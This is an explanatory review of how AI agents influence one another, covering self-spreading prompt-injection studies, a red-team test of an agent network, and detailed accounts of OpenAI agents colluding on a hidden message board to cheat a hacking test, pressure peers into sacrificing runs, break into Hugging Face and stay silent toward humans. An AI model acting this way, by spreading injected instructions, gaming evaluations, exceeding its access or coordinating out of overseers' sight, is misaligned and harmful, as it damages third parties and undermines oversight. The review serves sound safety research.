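A harmful message can reach many agents if it gets each of them to pass it on. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a simulated town of 10 agents that talked in random pairs, the message reached all of them in about five turns. With 50 agents, it took about eleven. The message spread this way only when it also got the agents' memory system to rate it as highly important. Otherwise, the agents stopped recalling it and it died out after three turns. GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising and ignoring the message, but when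 it failed to do so, it carried out the instructions more accurately.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used an image with specially altered pixels, instead of text, to jailbreak agents. They placed it in the memory of one of a million simulated agents, all running the open model LLaVA-1.5. Nearly all the agents were behaving harmfully after 27 to 31 rounds of paired chats.

Their analysis borrows from the mathematics of epidemics. If c is the share of agents that carry the image, it changes over time as

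dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here β is the chance that a carrier passes the image to an agent that doesn't have it, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. β is divided by 2 because only the half of the agents that ask questions in each round can pass the image on. If β is greater than 2γ, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, three quarters of the agents end up as carriers. If γ rises to 0.4, the image eventually disappears. A defence can therefore let some transmissions through if agents lose the image quickly enough. Population size offers little protection, because under ideal conditions for the attacker, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

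Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested self-spreading messages on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source system for running agents. A trial succeeded only if the target saved the message in its own settings, acted on it after a restart and passed it on. Over 2,250 trials with five models, 63% succeeded. The attacking agent could try up to three times in each trial. The last column of this table shows what three attempts would achieve if each independently had the same chance of success as the first:

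| Model | First attempt | Up to three attempts | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 90% |
| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 86% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 84% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 53% |

Retries helped less than chance alone would predict for all five models, so the results don't support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that repeated contact weakens a model's safeguards. More likely, the models' responses vary between attempts, and some attacks rarely work on a particular model however often the attacker repeats them.

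Whether the attack succeeded depended more on how it reached an agent than on the harmful task. It succeeded in 82% of trials when one agent recommended an infected add-on to another, compared with 55% for a direct message and 51% for a web page. The add-on infected even Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant model, in 53% of trials.

Direct messages also spread less far, reaching an average of three agents in a row out of a possible five, compared with 4.8 for the add-on. As agents reworded the message, it changed from a coordinator's order to a peer's suggestion and became less effective. The agents may have been responding to apparent authority, but the rewording also made the instructions vaguer, which could explain the decline by itself.

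Agents didn't recover on their own. In all 90 trials of a separate test, the saved message was still in the agent's settings after five restarts. Running the agents in an isolated environment stopped the attack completely.

### Microsoft's test on a live platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent represented a person and ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a version of GPT-5. The agents woke up every few minutes to post in a forum, send private messages, trade and vote on each other's posts. They had built up weeks of history and reputations before the test, which makes it more realistic than most experiments. The researchers found four kinds of failure that they wouldn't have seen by testing agents one at a time:

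- A message spread by itself. An attacker sent one agent a supposed relay game that asked it to return private data and forward the message to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed data and chose the next recipient. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, until the agents hit limits on how many actions they could take. It used more than 100 model calls, at the expense of the agents' owners.
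- A false accusation gained support. The attacker got one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, and prompted a few others to back it up. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. One agent objected to the thread and received more downvotes than upvotes.
- Checking a claim made things worse. Three fake accounts told an agent about the same invented audit and named each other as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied after this apparent confirmation. One listed its private contacts, and another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions.
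- An intermediary hid the attacker. The attacker asked one agent to help another get set up and report back. The helper wrote its own friendly questions, and over five messages it obtained medical and other personal details about the second agent's owner. The second agent had no way to see who had started the exchange.

A few agents became more cautious without anyone telling them to. One began posting warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions contained only a general rule about protecting its owner's data. Another wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later repeated the statement's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research reports that this behaviour limited how far attacks spread. It is hard to say by how much, because the report doesn't give attack success rates from before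 and after the behaviour appeared, and there was no comparison platform without the cautious agents.

The test shows that these failures can happen, but it doesn't measure how often they do. A later Microsoft article describes single messages spreading through more than 100 agents, but according to the original report, the platform had more than 100 agents and the message travelled through a group of six.

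Other work suggests that agents readily disclose information when a request looks like ordinary cooperation. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), a professor's agent received separate requests about the professor's availability and named the events on its calendar in every run. In another scenario, a stalker tried to use agents to arrange a meeting with their target while hiding their own involvement. This worked less often, partly because the stalker's agent frequently refused to send the request.

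*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a live exercise that, according to Microsoft Research, also covered influence between agents. In one case, agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, refusing only those that looked openly suspicious, and disclosed 124 email records. One agent declined to arrange a meeting with someone but revealed that person's private email address in the process. These requests came from people, so agents' willingness to help each other may just be part of a willingness to help anyone who asks.

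### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

A model can resist known attacks almost perfectly and still be open to new ones. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers used a simulated market of buying and selling agents to compare psychological persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompt injections in this market worked well on models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune.

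The network and market tests differed in their models as well as their settings, so comparing them doesn't establish that a network of agents is more dangerous than a market. Microsoft's live platform ran only OpenAI models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 might have resisted the attacks there as well. Its immunity in the market test also applies only to the injections the researchers tried.

Huang and colleagues then looked for attacks that a person wouldn't think of. They used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 bargaining strategies and tried them in a simpler market with one buyer and one seller. The seller valued each coffee bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between benefited both. In 1,000 negotiations between two GPT-5.1 agents without these strategies, neither side ever ended up worse off. When the buyer used the strategies, the seller sometimes accepted less than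 $4. In successful attacks, the buyer claimed, for example, that an international treaty capped the price of coffee or that its payment system was mathematically unable to offer more.

The sellers were deceived by false stories, not persuaded by honest argument. Huang and colleagues think the stories worked because safety training concentrates on tricks that fool people. A human seller would probably laugh at the coffee treaty, so models have few examples of anyone resisting it to learn from.

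### Persuasion or misplaced obedience

One way to tell whether an agent was persuaded is to ask whether the message would have worked without its reasons. In Lupinacci and colleagues' test, the second agent obeyed a command that came with no argument, and the image in *Agent Smith* contained no argument either, so neither case is persuasion in any useful sense.

The evidence suggests that such agents follow malicious instructions even when they have information that the sender isn't their user. When Lee and Tiwari labelled each message with the name of the agent that sent it, the attack's success rate fell by only 5%. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify from four models' internal activity, with at least 97.5% accuracy, whether a text was formatted as coming from the system, the user, a document or memory. The models therefore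 had information about the source, but this doesn't show that they used it to decide who was entitled to give them orders.

Some models recognise an attack and carry it out anyway. Five of the models that ran malware for a user had identified it as malicious. Such cases may be unusual, though. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* also describes a test that asked models to analyse a request before acting. In a re-run, the models carried out the attack in 509 cases and had detected the problem in only 25 of them.

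Reasons mattered more in the other tests. Hagendorff and colleagues' targets rarely answered the plain requests, and the agents that trusted the invented audit were responding to what looked like independent confirmation. But both attacks relied on false claims. The clearest example of persuasion without lies is the privacy statement on Microsoft's platform, which made other agents safer.

Most of the highest success rates therefore seem to reflect misplaced obedience or deception. Nobody has measured the exact split, which would require sending the same request from the same agent with and without its reasons. For current models, unlimited authority may be a larger danger than an attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* found that agents did more harm when nothing limited their authority than when they read untrusted instructions, with rates of 32% and 7% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

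Few of these agents were recruited, either. An agent can follow an instruction to forward a harmful message without sharing the attacker's goal or even knowing that there is one. The 42 agents in the accusation thread came closer to being recruited, because most joined in without a direct request from the attacker and some contributed their own evidence.

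## The OpenAI message board of July 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI recruited one another into a joint effort that no person had planned. Each was working on its own task in a test of hacking ability, and they were not supposed to communicate. They found a way to exchange messages, organised research into cheating on the test, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because their messages and written reasoning survive, this is the best-documented case of agents recruiting other agents outside an experiment.

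The main source is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the message board. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day as theirs, 26 August.

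### How the board grew

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw doesn't help the agent reach the flag. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

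On the evening of 8 July, an agent that took the name PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed that other agents were using the same store of software packages, and that it could leave text there for them to read. In its first message, it asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

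Even so, most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part. Most of those that did had a reason to look for help. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test, but OpenAI found that they accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task.

The agents joined the board without needing to be persuaded. Many were excited to find it, and one wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". They also had a common problem. In a shorter summary of the full investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a method for working out the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag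 by cheating. They called an agent that had already seen its flag this way "poisoned".

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so any of them could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the nonexistent check, and the recruiters' main argument depended on the same mistake.

### Coordinators and recruiters

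About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, so it could run for much longer. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI removed part of its name. PHASEONE10841 gave it a file of notes, and PHASEONE[big] began assigning work.

PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, about 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

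The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could own a piece of shared equipment, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. Agents often followed these rules, and some treated them as the limit of what they were allowed to do. In the investigators' paraphrase, one agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service reasoned that no one had asked it to hold off and that the board didn't prohibit using them. The board had no authority to permit their use. The rules could also be a formality, as when an agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

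Some of the board's research required an agent to risk its own task. To learn how the scoring worked, for instance, an agent had to submit its answer and end its run in a way that would send information back to the others. This could make it fail its task, and its run would be over before it could use what the others learned. PHASEONE[big] therefore appointed long-running agents as recruiters to find agents with little budget left and convince them to volunteer.

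Some of this willingness predated the recruiters. Several agents near the end of their budgets had tried the scoring experiment on 9 July, soon after another agent proposed it and before PHASEONE[big] took it up. One of them reasoned that it would never see the results but that helping would be altruistic. The experiments then largely stopped until the recruiters revived them. The recruiters' volunteers on 10 July seem to have learned nothing, but early the next day a dozen or more agents helped a recruit called URI23816B, which sent back part of the command that ran the scorer.

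On 9 July, one agent urged another, called 53927, to volunteer for a test that might crash it permanently. The second agent agreed, announced the test and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were using the same board to warn everyone not to repeat the test.

### Two agents asked to give up their tasks

The case of KAM1196A shows the recruiters' pressure most clearly. It unfolded in four steps:

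1. KAM1196A promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its task. It reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective."
2. It then tried to put the experiment off for two hours.
3. Another agent, ARVO36861B, told it to go ahead. The message argued that KAM1196A was already poisoned and so had no score to lose, and that the result would save hundreds of others. It ended, "please honor commit".
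4. KAM1196A hesitated. It wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness says go". It concluded, "We'll honor."

The first step looks like deference to a group and its coordinator, which has more to do with identity and authority than with argument. The third is an open appeal to commitment, and the word "continuity" in the fourth suggests that the appeal had some effect. KAM1196A had agreed to the full request at the start, so the appeal isn't quite the foot-in-the-door technique.

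The same message also made a cost-benefit argument, which KAM1196A repeated in its reasoning too. The transcript can't show whether the reminder or the argument mattered more. Testing this would require sending the argument about saving hundreds to an agent that had promised nothing, and the reminder alone to an agent that had made a promise.

Recruiters usually looked for agents that were about to run out of budget, but EARLY[big] had a very large budget left when other agents asked it to end its run for a scoring experiment. It also believed it was poisoned. It weighed the request in its reasoning: "sacrificing now yields oracle for team, but forfeits our chance?" ("Oracle" was the board's word for information about the scorer.) Other agents told it "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It then decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

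The word "team" suggests that EARLY[big] identified with the group, and the encouragement from other agents may have worked as social proof. But the part of the reply that Wijk and colleagues quote is an order without a reason. EARLY[big] came up with the argument on its own, so it may have obeyed first and then found a justification.

A third agent believed that it too was poisoned. Another agent told it to go ahead with the experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", meaning it could not recover if the experiment failed. It agreed, and listed "Team asks test." among its considerations.

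All three agents thought they were giving up almost nothing, but a poisoned agent could still have passed by submitting the flag it had already worked out. This looks like persuasion rather than deception, since the agents that asked them seem to have made the same mistake. PHASEONE[big], which appointed the recruiters, believed it was poisoned too. For the target, though, the result was much the same as if the recruiter had lied. None of the quoted messages contained a threat of a penalty, so there is no sign of coercion.

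The volunteers also can't have expected a favour in return, as people often do from members of their own group, because an agent can't receive one after its run has ended. Wijk and colleagues found only a few explicit trades on the board and didn't notice agents taking others' work while contributing nothing.

The agents had a sense of belonging to a group. They wrote about "peers" and "the collective", and Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (2026) reports that they also used "swarm". But no agent argues in the published messages that another should comply because it is an AI. The recruiters appealed to the interests of hundreds of agents stuck on the same test, which is closer to an appeal to teammates.

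These cases don't show how often recruitment worked, because nobody has counted how many agents the recruiters approached or how many turned them down. Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that KAM1196A carried out its experiment or find out what happened to EARLY[big]. They pieced together the message to KAM1196A from two fragments and aren't certain their reconstruction is accurate.

At least one agent decided against such a risk. Agent 49903, which had first proposed the scoring experiment, prepared an ambitious version for the end of its own run. It then estimated that the method would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, and removed it minutes before submitting. Unlike the recruits, it was more than 90% confident in the evidence that its flag would be accepted. This suggests that the others were willing largely because they believed they had nothing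 to lose.

### Joining the attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the same research. Agents hoped that Hugging Face held records of other attempts at the test, which might reveal how the scorer worked. Early on 11 July, one agent showed that it could get data out of Hugging Face's servers, and a second reproduced the result and posted it. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

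The figure of over 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Some of them took part only briefly. About 700 agents joined the attack in total, so roughly 200 must have come from outside this group. Agents that arrived during the attack joined it very quickly.

Agents knew they weren't supposed to do this. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is a clear statement of social proof, but it comes from one agent. The post that set off the rush also gave the others a method and evidence that it worked, so it's hard to tell how much social proof contributed. Vaid's experiments on copied cheating had the same difficulty.

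Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label their apparent reasons. Most had several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
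| A direct assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

These numbers suggest that recruiters didn't talk most of the agents into the attack, and that hearing about the opportunity may have been enough. Only 25 of the 100 agents had an assignment, and only 21 mentioned helping others. Almost all of them (97) wanted information about the scorer, including at least 22 of those with an assignment and at least 18 of those that mentioned helping others. The AI agents that picked one main motive for each of the 100 chose understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

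Still, the table probably understates the board's influence. An agent that joined to learn about the scorer was pursuing a goal that posts on the board had promoted for days. Soon after PHASEONE[big] arrived, for example, it received a message saying that the scorer was strict about how agents obtained their flags. Other agents may have reached the same belief by reading the paper alone, but on the board it became a research programme with assigned roles. Most of the board's influence may have come before anyone posted a way into Hugging Face.

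The labels are also uncertain. The investigators didn't have time to check them closely, and an agent's written reasons may not be what caused its decision. The sample came from a single hour, just after the method had spread, so agents that joined earlier may have had different motives. Measuring susceptibility properly would also require a comparison group of agents with the same impossible tasks but no board to read, and the investigation covered only agents that had used the board.

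### Refusals, a veto and silence

A few agents held back. One noticed that another agent was probably behind some uploads to Hugging Face, judged the activity malicious, and decided to avoid it. This is the only complete refusal that Wijk and colleagues describe. Another agent gained the ability to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided on ethical grounds not to use it, but kept using its stolen credentials.

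In one case, the group restrained a member. An agent had found a way to send email from a system the agents had broken into, and it considered politely asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It worried that this might count as social engineering, so it asked the board for consent or a veto. An agent called 38148c vetoed the plan as unwanted contact with a real person, and the first agent obeyed. 38148c had itself found the first working Hugging Face credentials and developed the method that started the rush, so its objection was to deceiving or bothering a person rather than to the break-in.

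The veto worked through the same channel as the recruitment. An agent that defers to its peers can be talked out of a bad action as well as into one, so the outcome depends heavily on which peer answers first. In this case, the first answer happened to come from an agent that had ethical reservations about email.

A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans to the hacking or cheating, and none of them did. According to the AI analysis, some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it, though they didn't look for one. Some raised their concerns on the board instead. One agent saw a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it addressed the call to the other agents.

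The agents may have stayed silent for reasons other than loyalty. They had no user to talk to during the test, and Wijk and colleagues found little sign that they were trying to hide from people. Most of their attempts at concealment targeted the scorer and automated security checks. But an agent that accepts its peers as the proper authority has less reason to turn to a human.

### Copies of one model

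About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, which Wijk and colleagues call the "highly-persistent internal model". The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. Seven hundred copies making the same choice are much weaker evidence about AI agents in general than 700 different models would be, because the copies share whatever tendencies their training produced.

The agents may also have been easier to recruit because they were copies of the same model. They often understood messages that seem far too brief for an outsider to follow, which Wijk and colleagues suggest is because the same model wrote and read them. An argument that one copy finds convincing enough to write is presumably more likely to convince another copy. Nobody has tested this on the internal model, because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and the investigators couldn't query it.

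OpenAI states that it trained the model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, so some of what looks like persuasion may be a trained habit of accepting work from teammates. The agents may simply have taken the requests and assignments they received on the board as instructions. KAM1196A's phrase "We should obey collective" fits this explanation better than it fits the agent being persuaded by argument.

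The evidence also depends on AI readers. The transcripts were very long and the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. Coverage was good, with 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages traced to the exact action that wrote them, but the AI readers' judgment was less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that these readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and might have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

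In one example, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a Hugging Face project under an innocent description. The first AI reader didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have made the change sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved it. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

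### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages to other agents that "caused those models to deviate from their goal". It gives quantitative evidence for the first two factors. Besides the figures on unsolved tasks, it found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part in the board. But it reports no run in which the same agents faced the same tasks without one another's messages, so the published evidence does not show that the messages caused the deviation.

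OpenAI trains models to share work through an official tool, but found that during training they had sometimes learned to use improvised channels when the tool wasn't available. In May, for example, an agent that couldn't get a file it needed left a note in the package store asking others to upload it, and other agents began adding their own notes. Training rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training run behind the internal model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

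A timeline compiled by the programmer Simon Willison fits this explanation. In it, OpenAI began training the persistent model on 11 June, with access to the messages that earlier models had left. OpenAI replaced the package store on 6 July and erased those messages, but agents were posting again within three days. Erasing the messages couldn't undo a habit the model had already learned in training. The agents that joined in July may have done so readily because they had spent weeks finding other agents useful.

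In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also tested models with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The models attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often as they did with the lighter instructions used for testing. This suggests that a similar outbreak is much less likely among ordinary deployed agents. However, the experiments measured attacks during ExploitGym, and OpenAI doesn't report whether the agents also became harder for their peers to recruit.

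The two reports differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI describes them mainly as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in learning how to trick the scorer, because they already had the flags and many were sure their tasks were impossible. The difference matters for recruitment because an agent looking for its own answer gains little from helping strangers with other tasks, whereas a way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent on the board.

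### Missed warnings and limits on the investigation

Much of the outside criticism concerned what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the company's report, points out that an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board several times, including in late May, and neither stopped the work nor told senior staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a security alert on 27 June, which staff traced to agents using an improvised board. They decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI acknowledges that leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't recognise the board's significance at the time.

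Others noted how little OpenAI let the outside investigators examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They therefore couldn't study how the agents had learned to use message boards, which OpenAI considers part of the cause. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

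The period after 13 July was also out of scope, although agents kept coming to the board. A later group rediscovered it and began signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them, a practice the first group had introduced on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. Most of the original agents had stopped running a week earlier, including all eleven that the AI analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack.

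## Agents observed on public websites

On public websites, outsiders see only what agents post, not the written reasoning that Redwood Research could quote from the Hugging Face attack. Two large public records of agents writing to one another come from Moltbook, a social network for agents, and from a nearly abandoned German wiki where OpenAI's agents swapped answers to a test. No researcher decided which agents would see which messages on either site, so it is hard to tell whether agents influenced one another or would have behaved alike anyway.

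### Moltbook and its members

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, is a discussion site like Reddit, except that only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, wrote that he wanted his bot to do something other than answer emails, according to NPR (2026). Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

The agents typically run on OpenClaw, which wakes them every four hours or more to browse the site and decide whether to post. Their owners can give them a personality, such as calm or aggressive. The site doesn't assign them a task. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) notes that they post alongside other jobs, such as personal assistance or programming.

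The number of registered agents is a poor measure of how many took part. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1.6 million in early February, but the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database. Gal Nagli, a Wiz researcher, said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts.

Studies of what agents wrote cover far fewer agents. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 47,241 agents, which produced 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments in 23 days. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows 148,000 agents for a month. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) covers the 78 days up to 14 April.

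### Whether agents changed after reading others

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents influenced one another's writing. They used a program that turns each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that they could calculate how similar any two posts were. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with about 20 posts the agent had written before the comment and 20 it wrote afterwards:

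influence = average similarity of later posts − average similarity of earlier posts

If an agent that usually wrote about programming commented on a post about religion and then wrote about religion, the result would be positive. The researchers did the same calculation for random same-day posts that the agent had not commented on. Both sets of results centred on zero and largely overlapped, so commenting on a post had no measurable effect on what the average agent wrote next.

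Votes didn't affect what agents posted either. Li and colleagues took each agent's posts ten at a time and checked whether the next ten moved towards its most popular posts and away from its least popular ones. The posts moved this way no more than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. The subjects agents posted about drifted a little over time, but in unrelated directions and not towards the site's average. The researchers call this "interaction without influence".

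The result is good evidence that agents rarely took up one another's subjects, but weaker evidence about persuasion. Posts that argue for and against the same claim can score as very similar because they share a subject, so the measure might miss an agent that reversed its opinion. An agent that mostly comments on its favourite subjects also has little room to move closer to them. The random posts are an imperfect comparison because the agent may have read some of them without commenting. Only agents with many posts can have 20 both before and after a comment, and the most active agents drifted least.

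One would also expect inertia from the way these agents run. An agent presumably has its owner's description of its personality in context every time it starts a session, but a post it commented on several days ago is probably no longer in context unless it saved a note.

*MoltNet* comes close to the opposite conclusion, reporting that agents respond strongly to social rewards, converge on the norms of particular communities and enforce them. The two studies' findings on norms may be compatible, because an agent can adopt the conventions of one forum without moving towards the average of the whole site. Their findings on rewards are harder to reconcile. Neither study controlled which posts received votes, so some of the apparent response to rewards could come from owners who saw a post do well and told their agent to write more like it.

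Attention on Moltbook was very unequal, but it didn't produce lasting leaders. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes. When Li and colleagues ranked agents by who commented on whom, the leading agents changed from day to day. The researchers also posted questions asking who the influential members were. There was no consensus in the replies, and some referred to members or posts that didn't exist.

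Some attempts at influence would leave no trace on the site even if they worked. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that the Simula Research Laboratory found prompt injections in 2.6% of Moltbook content. An agent that obeyed one might have acted on its owner's files or accounts, where nobody studying Moltbook would see the effect.

### Separating agents from their owners

An owner can tell an agent what to post, and for a time anyone with the right access key could post as the agent. Ning Li looked for signs of this in the timing of posts by 22,020 agents. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person who steps in will disrupt them. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

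CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

Gaps of 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.1, while gaps of half an hour, 1 hour and 20 hours give one well above 1. Ning Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as probably autonomous and those with a CoV above 1 as probably prompted by people. Of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5% were in the autonomous group, 36.8% were in the human-prompted group and the rest were in between.

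Ning Li checked the timing measure using a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Among agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that irregular agents have attentive owners, but the shutdown could distort the measure. If the calculation included the shutdown, an agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.4 and would look human-prompted.

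A regular schedule doesn't show that an agent acted independently either. It suggests that nobody interrupted the agent, but the agent may have been following its owner's instructions in every session.

The study also found little conversation on Moltbook. About 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and when one autonomous agent commented on another's post, the second almost never reciprocated. The site therefore had few of the close bonds and little of the intensive interaction that Snow and Phillips found essential to religious conversion.

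### Crustafarianism

Even so, Moltbook's best-known story is about conversion. In a 30 January post on X, quoted by the online magazine Refresher, an owner said that an agent had designed a religion, written its theology and made a website while the owner slept, and that by morning there were 43 prophets. The religion is called Crustafarianism, and its beliefs include "memory is sacred" and "the shell is mutable".

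New Humanist's *Artificial intelligence agents seem to have created their own religion, Crustafarianism* describes an agent called RenBot that introduced five tenets, three rituals, 32 verses and an oath of prophets. The Church of Molt claims 1,061 adherents on its website. It is hard to say whether that is a large number, because it would be less than 0.1% of the 1.6 million registered agents but about 5% of the 22,020 in Ning Li's data. Nobody has counted the agents that read about Crustafarianism and ignored it, as Eileen Barker could count the people who attended Unification Church workshops and didn't join.

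It is also unclear how much joining involved. An agent can recite an oath in one message, and a list of adherents doesn't show whether any of them behaved differently afterwards. Writing one verse doesn't clearly make an agent part of a continuing effort, and an agent that joined because its owner told it to wasn't recruited by another agent.

Owners probably had a large part in the story, though nobody has measured how large. Ning Li traced six viral Moltbook phenomena to the first agents that posted about them, and none of these agents was clearly autonomous. Three posted at irregular times, one had mixed timing and two had posted too little to classify. Since half of the cases were unclear, they don't quite support Li's conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". Shaanan Cohney, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Melbourne, called Moltbook "performative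 art" and thought that bots probably hadn't created a religion entirely on their own.

Even if the owner was asleep, as claimed, they could have steered the agent by choosing its personality and goals before going to bed. The posts themselves aren't fully reliable evidence either, because Nagli was able to edit any post before the site fixed its security flaws.

### Pooled answers on a German wiki

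On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, mostly on DSE wiki, a German-language programming site that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wikis as impromptu message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

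The agents were supposed to look things up on the web but not write to it. Each had a series of questions, usually five, about statistics on US states. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of about 43 minutes, and then only 65 seconds for a later one. The break was much more useful to an agent that already knew the later questions, and other agents on the same series might have seen them. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* quotes one request: "If you are ahead on the same sequence, please append later states here."

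Another agent urged others to post their final question before answering it, since their session would probably end once they answered. Posting the question could help only other agents, like the experiments that volunteers ran on the July message board, but it required much less of the agent.

The agents first managed to write to DSE wiki on 24 May and began by posting lists of useful links. On 16 June, activity jumped, and they started addressing one another directly and working together to cheat. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) dates the start of coordination to within fifteen minutes. Activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, a day after the first visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI.

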